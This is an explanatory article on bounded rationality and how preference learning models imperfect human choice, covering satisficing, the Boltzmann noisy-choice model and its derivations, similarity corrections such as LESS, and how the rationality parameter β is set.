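# Bounded rationality and how preference learning models it

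## What is a boundedly rational chooser, and why must a preference learner model one?

Bounded rationality is the study of how people choose when they lack the knowledge, time or computing power to find the best option. Doyle (1997), in *Bounded Rationality*, defined it as "rationality as exhibited by decision makers of limited abilities". The idea took shape in economics in the 1950s and has since spread to psychology, philosophy and computer science. Preference learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. Its main evidence is people's choices, which can be misleading when made in haste or ignorance. For example, if someone buys the wrong train ticket by mistake, a preference learner that doesn't account for mistakes would infer that they wanted that ticket.

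### The unbounded benchmark

Saying that a chooser falls short requires a standard, and decision theory's standard begins with preferences. A ≽ B means that the chooser likes A at least as much as B. Her preferences are complete if, for any two options, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (if both hold, she is indifferent). They are transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives these two conditions as a preliminary account of rational preference, and notes that even they are contentious. Completeness is easier to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* treats it as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and a person who has no settled ranking between a career in nursing and one in forestry does not seem irrational.

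Most real options are uncertain, so the theory deals in prospects: lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Two more axioms cover them. The Archimedean axiom rules out outcomes that are infinitely better than others: if P ≽ Q ≽ R, then some mixture of P and R leaves the chooser indifferent between the mixture and Q. Independence requires that if P ≽ Q, mixing both with the same third prospect in the same proportion does not reverse the ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a chooser who satisfies all of these conditions ranks prospects by their expected utility,

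V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is a number for how much she values it. To someone whose utility is simply money, even odds of losing €10 or winning €20 are worth €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the prospect is worth nothing.

Besides having good preferences, the ideal chooser must have probabilities that fit the world and be able to do the sum, however long it is. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

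### Simon's objection, and satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the social scientist Herbert Simon criticized the concept of "economic man", an imaginary person with ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to compute his best course. (The name "bounded rationality" came two years later.) Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations, or could, in choices of any complexity. He granted that the unconscious might calculate better than the conscious mind, but without evidence that it does, he thought it reasonable to look for a different process.

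Simon used chess as an example. In the middle game, eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon tried searching two middle-game positions only for a clearly won position, and he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. A player who searches this way looks for a good move without trying to prove that it is the best.

This way of choosing is now called satisficing. The chooser looks through the options until one meets a preset threshold, the aspiration level, and takes it. Simon's everyday example was a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but offers tend to arrive one at a time, and he may have to answer each before he hears the next, so he may never get to compare the two.

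In an appendix, Simon worked out the seller's optimal threshold. On any given day, the best acceptance price equals the sale price the seller can expect if he refuses today and sets his later prices optimally. To calculate it, he needs virtually complete information about future offers, which a seller lacks. So Simon described a seller with "a more bumbling kind of rationality", who starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as he sees what offers come in. He proposed that aspiration levels in general adjust in the same way, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find.

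Many economists replied that the satisficer is an optimiser once one accounts for the resources that searching and thinking use. Resource rationality, the view that a mind makes the best use of its limited time and computation, descends from that reply. Simon had already answered that the chooser does not generally know how much searching and thinking will use, so she cannot optimise over it. The dispute matters less for learning preferences from choices, because on either account the option a person takes need not be the one she would rank highest after looking at everything.

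### Three ways to fall short

Limits on computation are only one kind of bound. A woman with ten errands may know every address and want the shortest route, but ten stops allow 3,628,800 orders, too many for her to compare, so she chooses a reasonably short route.

Limits on information can lead to a poor choice even when the chooser reasons faultlessly from what she knows. A shopper may pay full price for coffee because she does not know that the shop round the corner sells it for less, or because she walks past the discount sign without noticing it. Simon's notation allows for such limits by separating the options open to a chooser from the smaller set that she "considers".

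People also rank options inconsistently. A man sets his alarm for six so that he can go running, but at six he turns it off because he now prefers to stay in bed. Other people reverse their rankings when a third option is added, or when the label on the mince reads "80% lean" instead of "20% fat".

Inconsistency is also the bound that observers are quickest to attribute by mistake. The axioms constrain a person's preferences at a single moment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, preferences that conflict across time are not evidence of irrationality, since people change their minds. Even an animal that gathers food at the best possible rate can make choices that look intransitive over time, because the food available now indicates what will be available soon. The man with the alarm shows a bound only if he has done more than change his mind, for example if he regrets the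 lie-in by eight and sets the alarm again that night.

### From behaviour back to reward

Preference learners work mainly with demonstrations and pairwise comparisons. A demonstration is a record of a person carrying out a task, such as a driver's route through a city. A pairwise comparison is a record of which of two options a person picked.

The field's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning about acting well over many steps. A state is the situation the chooser is in, and an action is something she can do there. A policy is a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The reward is a number for how much she values an option or outcome. Economists call it utility, and it is what the learner tries to infer. When a task has several steps, the reward of the next step alone is a poor guide to what to do. For example, a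 hungry person may walk through unpleasant rain to get dinner. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the chooser can expect if she takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy, often the best one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chat assistants, relies largely on comparisons. People pick the better of two responses, and developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the assistant to give responses that score well.

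In both cases behaviour goes in and a reward has to come out, and Bayes' rule states how:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The last factor is the prior, the learner's belief about the person's reward before watching her. The left-hand side is what the learner should believe afterwards. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the right-hand side must still be divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one.) The middle factor, the choice model, is the probability that a person with a given reward would behave in this way. The observed behaviour affects the learner's belief only through this factor.

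A learner can drop the prior and look for the reward that makes the behaviour most probable, but it still needs the choice model to compute that probability. A learner that takes people's choices at face value is also using a choice model, a very strong one that assigns probability one to the best option and zero to all the others.

### Seven dinners out of ten

Suppose a diner goes to the same restaurant ten times and chooses between dish A and dish B each time. She orders A seven times and B three times. What does she like?

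Suppose the learner assumes that the diner has fixed preferences and always chooses optimally. If her reward for A is even slightly higher, she orders A every time, so the record of seven As and three Bs has probability zero. The same is true if her reward for B is higher. The record is possible only if she is exactly indifferent, because then she may order either dish. (If she settles ties with a fair coin, the probability of exactly seven orders of A is 120/1,024, or about 12%.) The learner therefore becomes certain that she does not care which dish she gets, although her orders suggest that she leans towards A. But if the prior is spread smoothly over all possible rewards, an exact tie has prior probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero and the posterior is undefined.

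We can still treat the diner's choices as optimal if we assume her preferences changed, so that she wanted A on seven evenings and B on three. This may be true, since people tire of a dish. But a learner that allows any variation in preferences needs ten preferences to explain ten dinners, and it can't predict the eleventh.

Now suppose she is more likely to order the dish she prefers, but not certain to. If she orders A with probability 0.7 on each visit, the record has a probability of about 27%, a little more than twice its probability if she chose by coin flip. The learner now tentatively infers that she mildly prefers A, which seems about right for ten dinners.

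If she satisfices, she orders the first dish she comes to that meets her aspiration level. Suppose both dishes do, and the waiter happens to name A first on seven evenings. She then produces the same record, even if she likes B more. The record is equally probable whichever dish she prefers, so it should not change the learner's prior belief about her preference.

Simon had noticed the same difficulty in prediction. He wrote that when a chess player has several forced mates available, it is very hard to say which one the player will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which the player will examine them. The sale of a house is easier to predict because the order in which buyers arrive can be observed. Similarly, a learner that knew the order in which the diner heard the dishes could infer some of her preferences. If she is a strict satisficer and one evening hears B, keeps listening,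 and orders A, then B fell below her threshold and A did not, so she likes A more.

### People do this too

People also infer preferences from choices. If Alice orders the only boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich, an onlooker will suppose that she likes eggplant. If that box is also the only one with a cookie, the onlooker will be less sure. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave this example in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* and proposed that people make such judgements by inverting a choice model. They mainly used the noisy-choice model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

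A small worked case of theirs shows the arithmetic. Each kind of sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so before she chooses anything the expected worth of sweet X is 1.40. A bag is worth the sum of its sweets. Bayes' rule then gives:

| What the observer sees | Expected worth of X afterwards |
|---|---|
| She takes A and X over B and X | 1.40 |
| She takes A and X over B | 1.45 |
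| She takes X over A | 1.51 |
| She takes X over A and over B | 1.56 |

When X is in both bags, her choice gives no information about how much she likes X. When she takes two sweets over one, she may have wanted A, or just more sweets. Turning down two alternatives for X alone is the most informative of the four choices. These principles follow from the choice model and the prior without being written in separately.

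In the main experiment, 85 students sorted cards showing 47 such choices by how strongly each one suggested a liking for X. The items were sweets for 43 of the students and electric shocks to different parts of the body for the other 42, who judged how well the chooser tolerated X. The rank correlation between the model's ordering and the average human ordering was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, though the model was not fitted to the students' answers. Jern and colleagues also tested only half of the calculation, ordering the choices by how probable each would be for someone who liked X best. For sweets the correlation fell to −0.51. That ordering ignores how probable each choice was across all possible preferences, so a choice ranks at the top even if the chooser had only one bag to take.

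The rival method has no choice model. It scores a choice with a weighted sum of ten surface features, such as the number of items in the chosen bag and the number of options passed up. On choices held back from the fitting, this rule averaged 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks. A version with a penalty on large weights did better, at 0.85 for sweets and 0.88 for shocks, and nearly matched the inversion on shocks. Even so, this seems unlikely to let preference learners do without a choice model.

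Someone has to fit the weights to known answers, which here were the students' own rankings. A preference learner, however, has only the choices and must infer the preferences behind them.

For shocks, the averages overstate how well the theory fits individuals. A single-feature rule fitted better than the inversion for 21 of the 39 participants whose shock rankings were analyzed, though the best feature differed from person to person. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier paper by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, appears to report the same rankings, so it adds detail but no independent support. In that paper, the inversion best fitted the average rankings of two clusters totaling 20 participants. Feature rules did better for nine others, and ten people fell into no cluster. All the choosers on the cards were hypothetical, so the experiments measure how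 people infer preferences, but not how often those inferences are correct.

The sweets rankings barely reveal which choice model people use when they judge each other, since two other rules for noisy choice gave correlations of 0.97 and 0.96. But a further experiment by Jern and colleagues is evidence against the idea that people assume strict optimality. Thirty people compared eight pairs of observations, with the two observations in each pair designed to be equally informative if choosers always took the best option. In one pair, the only difference was how many times the chooser had made the same choice. A second identical choice by a perfect maximiser adds no information. On average, participants took the repetition as stronger evidence of a liking, and in all eight pairs their judgements leaned the way the noisy-choice model predicts. They would presumably not have concluded that the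 diner is indifferent. However, Jern and colleagues doubted that people expect noise everywhere, since hardly anyone would expect a chooser to waver between $10 and $20.

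## How does the standard noisy-choice model work?

The noisy-choice model is the usual way to fill in the middle factor of Bayes' rule. When a person chooses once from a set of options, the model gives option a the probability

P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(a′))

where R(a) is her reward for a and the sum runs over all her options, including a. Papers also call this rule Boltzmann-rational, softmax or logit. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she takes the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best one. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same amount to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. Mistakes also become rare quickly as the difference grows. If a dollar is worth one unit of reward and β = 1, she takes $10 over $20 about once in 22,000 choices.

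For a task with several steps, the action value replaces the reward:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, a))

Suppose a hungry person can stay home for a reward of 0, or walk through the rain for a reward of −1 and then eat dinner for a reward of 3. Walking has an action value of 2, so with β = 1 she walks with probability 88%. If the learner compared only the immediate rewards, −1 and 0, it would expect her to walk with probability 27%. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses both forms. A learner can also treat a whole route as one option and apply the one-off formula to its total reward, as *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) mainly does.

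With two options the formula becomes simpler. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = β·[R(A) − R(B)]

If we fold β into the scores, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. RLHF reward models usually rely on it.

For the diner who ordered dish A seven times out of ten, the observed log odds of choosing A are ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The best estimate of the gap between her rewards for A and B is therefore 0.85/β, which is 0.85 if β = 1 and 0.425 if β = 2. Her orders determine only the product of β and the gap, so the learner needs some other way to determine β. The estimate is also uncertain after only ten dinners. At β = 1, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to 2.2, so she may like B slightly more.

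Unlike a perfect maximiser's choices, a noisy chooser's choices also show how much she prefers one dish to the other, because she errs more often when the difference in reward is small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a similar result for people who are still learning what they like. If an observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero over time, it can learn which option is best, but no method can guarantee recovering the rewards. The observer can recover them, with a guaranteed bound on the error, if her choices follow the noisy-choice rule and her estimates converge on her true rewards. It inverts her choice frequencies, much as we did for the diner, but it has to know β and the sum of the rewards.

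### Why an exponential?

Several derivations lead to the exponential form, and they attribute the randomness to different things.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a choice rule from his choice axiom, a condition on choice probabilities alone. Under this rule, each option has a positive score, and a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total. If the diner's scores are 7 for A and 3 for B, the diner chooses A with probability 0.7. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that making the score an exponential function of reward gives the noisy-choice rule. This step is always mathematically possible, since any positive number is the exponential of some number. But it doesn't show that this number is a reward in the sense a preference learner needs, for example one that adds up over the steps of a task. Luce's derivation also doesn't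 identify what bound on the chooser produces this pattern of choices.

In 1974, the economist Daniel McFadden explained why choices might follow this model. In his account, a person always chooses the option that looks best to her, but each option looks better or worse than it is by a random amount. If these errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side), her choice probabilities are exactly those of the noisy-choice model. For two options, the difference between the two errors follows a logistic curve, which gives P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β·[R(A) − R(B)])).

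In this model, the diner's rationality is bounded because she misjudges how good the options are, and a higher β means smaller errors. Each error has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. At β = 1, that is larger than the 0.85 gap between her true values for the two options, which is why B so often looks better to her. Economists often interpret the random term instead as everything that affects the choice but that the observer can't see, such as how the kitchen smelled that evening. Under that interpretation, she may not have made any mistakes.

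Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the reasoning behind it. Suppose a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features of her route, such as minutes and tolls, with weights that the learner doesn't know. The learner looks for a policy with the same average minutes and tolls as hers. Any such policy earns as much reward as hers under her own weights, whatever they are. Many reward functions lead to policies that match, so the learner chooses the matching policy with the highest entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is the most random one. When the roads are predictable, this policy gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its weighted features, and the learner takes those weights as the driver's reward. In this derivation, the randomness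 represents what the learner doesn't know about the driver, not a limit on her rationality.

In 2010, Ziebart revised the method for environments that contain chance, replacing ordinary entropy with causal entropy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that ordinary entropy also counts the randomness of the environment, so it favours policies that lead to unpredictable places. A driver, for example, would appear to be drawn to erratic traffic lights. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the driver's actions, given what she has seen so far. Maximising it gives the sequential formula above, except that the value of each later state in Q is a smoothed maximum over the actions there instead of the best action's value. *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that maximising causal entropy subject to the matched averages is equivalent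 to choosing the weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable. Fitting the noisy-choice model by maximum likelihood therefore gives the same answer. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle to models of very large interacting populations.

Jeon and colleagues used the same principle to describe a limit on how well a person chooses. They looked for the most random choice probabilities whose expected reward is a fixed amount ε below the best option's, and again arrived at the noisy-choice model. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) explains that each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger ε means a lower β. At β = 1, the diner loses 0.85 on three evenings in ten, so her ε is about 0.25. If a person does worse than random choice, β is negative.

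Milli presents this as a simplified model of Simon's satisficing. The match is loose because the model fixes only an average and leaves out the order in which the chooser comes across the options.

### Paying for precision

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived the model from the cost of thinking. Their chooser starts with a default policy p₀, the probabilities with which she would choose if she didn't deliberate. Deliberation changes these to new probabilities p, and the more they change, the more she pays. She maximises

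Σ p(x)·R(x) − (1/β) · Σ p(x)·ln[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is her expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p₀, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if she sticks to her default. The factor 1/β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

Ortega and Braun derive the form of this cost from three conditions on narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost must depend only on the probability of the narrower set, add up when the narrowing happens in stages, and be higher for less probable sets. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm of the probability meets all three. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the cost with random search. If a person draws options at random until she hits a target that makes up an eighth of them, she needs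 eight draws on average, and the cost is (1/β)·ln 8. Each halving of the target adds (1/β)·ln 2.

For the diner, let β = 1, R(A) = 0.85 and R(B) = 0, and suppose that by default she is equally likely to order either dish.

| Probability of ordering A | Expected reward | Cost of deliberation | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
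| 100% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

She does best at 70%. To see why, write p for the probability of A and p₀ for its default value. If she raises p slightly, her expected reward grows at the rate R(A) − R(B), and her cost grows at the rate (1/β)·(ln[p/p₀] − ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)]). At the best p the two rates are equal. Rearranging gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β·[R(A) − R(B)] + ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

With an even default the last term is zero, which leaves the two-option formula. For any number of options, the solution is

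p(x) ∝ p₀(x)·exp(β·R(x))

and this too reduces to the ordinary noisy-choice rule when the default is uniform, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) points out.

What a preference learner infers depends heavily on the default. If the diner's habit is to order A seven times in ten, the last term accounts for the whole record, and her inferred gap is zero. If her habit is to order A nine times in ten, the gap is −1.35/β, so she likes B more and deliberation is partly overcoming the habit. In either case, a learner that assumes an even default would wrongly infer that she prefers A. Rational inattention leads to a formula of the same shape, with the penalty applied to gathering information about the options.

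One weakness of the divergence is that it ignores how close one action is to another. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) points out that the divergence is infinite for any policy that gives some probability to an action the default never takes, even if the two policies look close. So a driver who by default always leaves the motorway at exit 11 could never take exit 12, however much better it was.

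### One formula for many kinds of feedback

So far the options have been dishes and routes, but people reveal preferences in many other ways. Jeon and colleagues proposed treating most of these as noisy choices, which they call reward-rational choices. For each kind of feedback, the learner needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a "grounding", which is a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, since only behaviour has a reward. The learner can then use the noisy-choice formula to calculate how likely the person would be to choose each option under a given reward.

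| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour she could have shown | Itself |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switching off | Press the button, or don't | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction she might have given | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
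| Praise or punishment | One or the other | What the robot did, or what she expected it to do |

Pressing a robot's off switch, for example, has no reward by itself. But if the person could have let the robot carry on, the learner treats her press as a choice between two paths and infers that the one the robot was about to follow is probably worse than standing still.

The option set also affects what the learner can find out. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. When a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, her answer may show how she feels about the rug but reveals nothing about the goal. A demonstration does give information about the goal, because she could have shown a path that ended elsewhere. Similarly, a robot that never moves would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water." But if the person had wanted the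 robot to stay still, she would probably have asked for that, and the formula accounts for this because its denominator includes the other instructions she could have given.

If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of feedback. In the 2020 simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, when the robot knew little about the reward. Comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

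The weak point is that nobody observes most of these option sets. If a person doesn't know that the robot has an off switch, a learner that assumes she does will take her inaction as approval of everything the robot does. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the options can make the inference worse, and that a robot with a wrong model of the person may end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

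### A second copy of dish A

The noisy-choice model predicts that the ratio P(A)/P(B) depends only on the rewards for A and B, so it stays the same whatever other options are available. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is easy to test.

Suppose the restaurant prints dish A twice, under two names. The diner's scores were 7 for A and 3 for B. Now they are 7, 7 and 3, so the predicted probability that she eats A rises from 70% to 14/17, or about 82%, although the food hasn't changed. If she still eats A on 70% of evenings and splits those orders evenly between the two names, each name gets 35% of her orders and B gets 30%. The learner then infers a gap between A and B of ln(35/30)/β, about 0.15/β, when the true gap is about 0.85/β.

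The problem comes from the assumption in McFadden's derivation that every option has its own independent error. Listing A under a second name therefore gives it another chance to be overrated. But if the diner overrates the dish tonight, she presumably does so under both names.

Ortega and Braun's version can avoid the problem. If the diner's default assigns probability 1/4 to each of the two names for A and 1/2 to B, the formula returns 70%. They note that a new menu may change both the default and β. But unless both are fixed in advance, a modeller could adjust them to fit almost any response to a new menu.

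Near-duplicate options are rare on menus but common among routes and arm movements, and Bobu and colleagues argue that this makes the problem serious in robotics. When a person demonstrates a path that resembles many others, the noisy-choice model learns too little from it, because the denominator includes many similar paths with similar rewards. The model learns too much from an unusual path.

Their fix, LESS (for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides the exponential of each option's reward by a measure of how many similar options there are. The two names for A then score 7/2 each and B scores 3, so the diner again eats A 70% of the time. For paths, similarity decreases smoothly as the distance between their features grows.

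To test the idea on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path to the goal. One group had one path on each side, both the same length, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group had two more paths of that length on the right, and 41% of them went left. From the first group's choices, the noisy-choice model predicts 23% for the second group, and LESS predicts 47.5%.

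That result is much closer to the LESS prediction than to the noisy-choice prediction. It differed statistically significantly only from the noisy-choice prediction, but the second group had just 37 people. An equivalence test could show only that the result was within about 16 percentage points of the LESS prediction. The analysis also treats the first group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from about 40 people. Allowing for its sampling error would make the rejection of the noisy-choice model borderline. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicts.

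In simulations, Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each of two models, the standard model and LESS, and had both models infer the reward. Each did better on the demonstrations it had generated. LESS therefore improves inferences about rewards to the extent that people choose as it describes.

They then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. The denominator covers every possible path, which is too many to add up, so a learner uses a random sample. A good method's results shouldn't depend much on which sample it draws, and the test measured this consistency because nobody knew the people's true rewards. With one demonstration at a time, LESS was more consistent on the laptop task for samples of up to 100 paths, and the difference disappeared with 300 or more. When the learner pooled all 12 demonstrations,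 the noisy-choice model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few unusual demonstrations dominate its inference, which makes its answers stable but not necessarily right. The plain formula has remained standard, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used it in 2026 without correcting for similar options.

### Mistakes without a pattern

The main conceptual objection to the noisy-choice model is that it treats mistakes as random, when real mistakes are often systematic. Its probabilities depend on the true reward of every option, as though the person knew what each one was worth and then slipped at random. For any positive β, the better of two options is therefore the more likely choice. But a shopper who would rather save money may pay full price for coffee every morning because she doesn't know about the cheaper coffee round the corner. Since no positive β makes paying more the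 likelier choice for her, the inference drawn from the model is that she prefers to pay more, and each further purchase strengthens it.

Ortega and colleagues describe a search that produces exactly the noisy-choice probabilities while the person looks at only some of the options, so she doesn't need to know every option's value. She draws an option x from her default policy and accepts it with probability exp(β·[R(x) − R*]), where R* is an aspiration level. If she rejects it, she draws again.

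If the diner's aspiration level equals her reward for A, she accepts A whenever it comes up and accepts B with probability exp(−0.85), or about 3/7. When each look is equally likely to turn up A or B, she ends up with A 70% of the time, after looking at 1.4 dishes on average. The number of looks depends on how common good options are, not on the total number of options, so the method also works with a million options.

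This search is close to Simon's satisficing, with a threshold that sometimes lets worse options through. But the aspiration level must be at least as high as the reward of the best option. If the diner set it at her reward for B, she would accept whatever came up first and eat each dish half the time. So she still needs a good idea of how well she could do, and she must correctly judge each option she looks at. The search doesn't explain the coffee shopper, who is wrong about what is on offer.

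Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise point out that the noisy-choice rule describes only a failure to optimise, not learning or exploration. Someone who is still finding out which films she likes, for example, will try genres she later drops. To represent her, they apply the rule to her current estimates of her rewards and add a separate assumption about how those estimates improve.

The case for using the model anyway is largely practical, because it keeps a single mistaken choice from ruining the inference. Suppose β = 1 and a learner is trying to infer whether the diner prefers A by 2 or B by 2. If she orders B, the odds that she prefers B rise by a factor of about 7.4, and a later order of A shifts them back. If the learner assumed that she always orders what she prefers, one order of B would permanently rule out the hypothesis that she prefers A.

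The model is also easy to fit, at least for comparisons. The denominator has only two terms, and if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the log-probability of the data has no local maxima besides the global one, so a simple local search can find the best weights. Demonstrations are harder to fit because the denominator has a term for every possible path, and the number of paths is enormous.

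Some evidence suggests that the model can also work when people deliberately deviate from it. Someone teaching a robot may exaggerate, for example by steering much further from a rug than she would alone. Milli compared learners that assume ordinary noisy choice with learners that assume the person is teaching. She proved that the noisy-choice assumption is more robust when it is unclear whether the person is teaching, and experiments with human data supported the result.

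## How is the degree of rationality set, and what does a wrong value cost?

The diner's ten dinners fixed only one number, about 0.85, which is the product of β and the gap between her rewards for A and B. Another thousand dinners would make the estimate of that product more precise but would not separate its two factors. The same is true with more dishes and in tasks with several steps, because halving every reward also halves every action value, and doubling β cancels this out exactly.

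So a wrong constant β does little damage if a learner has plenty of one kind of feedback. It scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, which changes neither the ranking of the dishes nor the policy that earns the most reward. This makes β easy to ignore. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) noted in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose one value by rule of thumb for every kind of feedback.

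The scale matters when someone compares different people's rewards. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) considers a grid operator that asks households which changes to their heating or laundry schedules they would rather accept. The operator wants the lowest total cost. Suppose two households have the same costs, but one answers more consistently. If the operator assumes the same β for both, the more consistent household seems to have larger costs, so the operator changes the other household's schedule instead.

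### Where a wrong value changes the answer

With little data, the learner's conclusions depend heavily on its prior, which also sets a scale for the reward. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to the diner preferring A by 2 and preferring B by 2, and no probability to anything else. She then orders B once. The learner's probability that she prefers B rises to 55% with β = 0.1, 88% with β = 1, and 99.8% with β = 3. The learner can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the gap, because the prior fixes the gap at 2. If the prior instead allows gaps of any size, enough dinners will outweigh it, and a wrong β again only rescales the reward.

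More data doesn't help if β varies and the learner assumes that it is constant. Suppose the diner is rushed at lunch (β = 0.5), when she chooses A over B 62% of the time, and relaxed in the evening (β = 2), when she chooses A over C 73% of the time. A learner that uses β = 1 throughout infers that B is worse than A by 0.5 and C is worse than A by 1. In fact B is worse by 1 and C by only 0.5, so the learner ranks B above C when she prefers C, and more meals increase the probability it assigns to this wrong ranking. The same thing can happen when a careful person and a careless one with identical tastes answer different questions and the learner uses one β for both.

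Combining several kinds of feedback raises the same problem. Suppose the diner picks A in an unhurried comparison, where her β is 10, and then taps B on a fiddly ordering screen, where it is 0.1. If the learner again considers only two possibilities, that she prefers A by 2 or B by 2, the comparison shifts the log odds by 20 towards A and the tap shifts them by 0.2 towards B. A learner that gives both the same β treats the two choices as cancelling out. Rescaling the reward can't fix this, because one kind of evidence needs more weight and the other needs less.

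### Measuring β

A learner can separate β from the reward only if some reward is known in advance. Ghosal and colleagues assign a person a reward to aim for, record her feedback, and pick the β that makes that feedback most probable. If the diner were told to act as though A were worth one point more than B, and chose A seven times in ten, the estimate of β would be 0.85. The learner then holds β at this value when it infers an unknown reward.

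Landolt and colleagues assume in their main analysis that β is known, but they outline a way to measure it with money. The operator asks a household to choose between two offers that pay different amounts for the same schedule change. The household's cost is the same under both offers and cancels, so the log odds of choosing the higher payment equal β times the difference in payment. If the household chooses an offer that pays €1 more 88% of the time, β is 2 per euro. If it also chooses to shift its laundry rather than its heating 73% of the time when the payments are equal, β times the cost difference is 1, so shifting the laundry costs it €0.50 less.

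But hardly anyone would turn down a free euro, and as Jern and colleagues said of $10 and $20, people don't waver over such choices. The measured β would therefore be enormous, and a poor measure of how reliably the household compares laundry with heating. Landolt and colleagues chose identical changes to simplify the analysis, but point out that any pair would work in principle. Different changes with different payments seem more likely to give a β that applies to the real questions.

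A learner can also infer β and the reward together from ordinary choices, as Ghosal and colleagues suggest, but only if something fixes the scale of the reward. For example, the learner could define the diner's favourite dish as worth 1 and her least favourite as worth 0. With only two dishes, her record then gives β = 0.85 by definition. This convention doesn't affect how her dishes are ranked, and it lets the learner compare how consistently she chooses at lunch and in the evening. But the learner still can't tell whether she has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully. If two people have the same reward, the learner can infer the ratio of their βs from their choices, because the more reliable person's log odds are larger by the same factor on every question.

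### Too high or too low

Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of β with three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons and stops. For a stop, the person sees the path a robot plans to take and chooses when to halt it. In the model, the probability that the person chooses a given moment is proportional to the exponential of β times the reward collected up to then.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people moving around small grids in which the colour of each square determined its reward. The learner estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more. They measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the real one. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true value.

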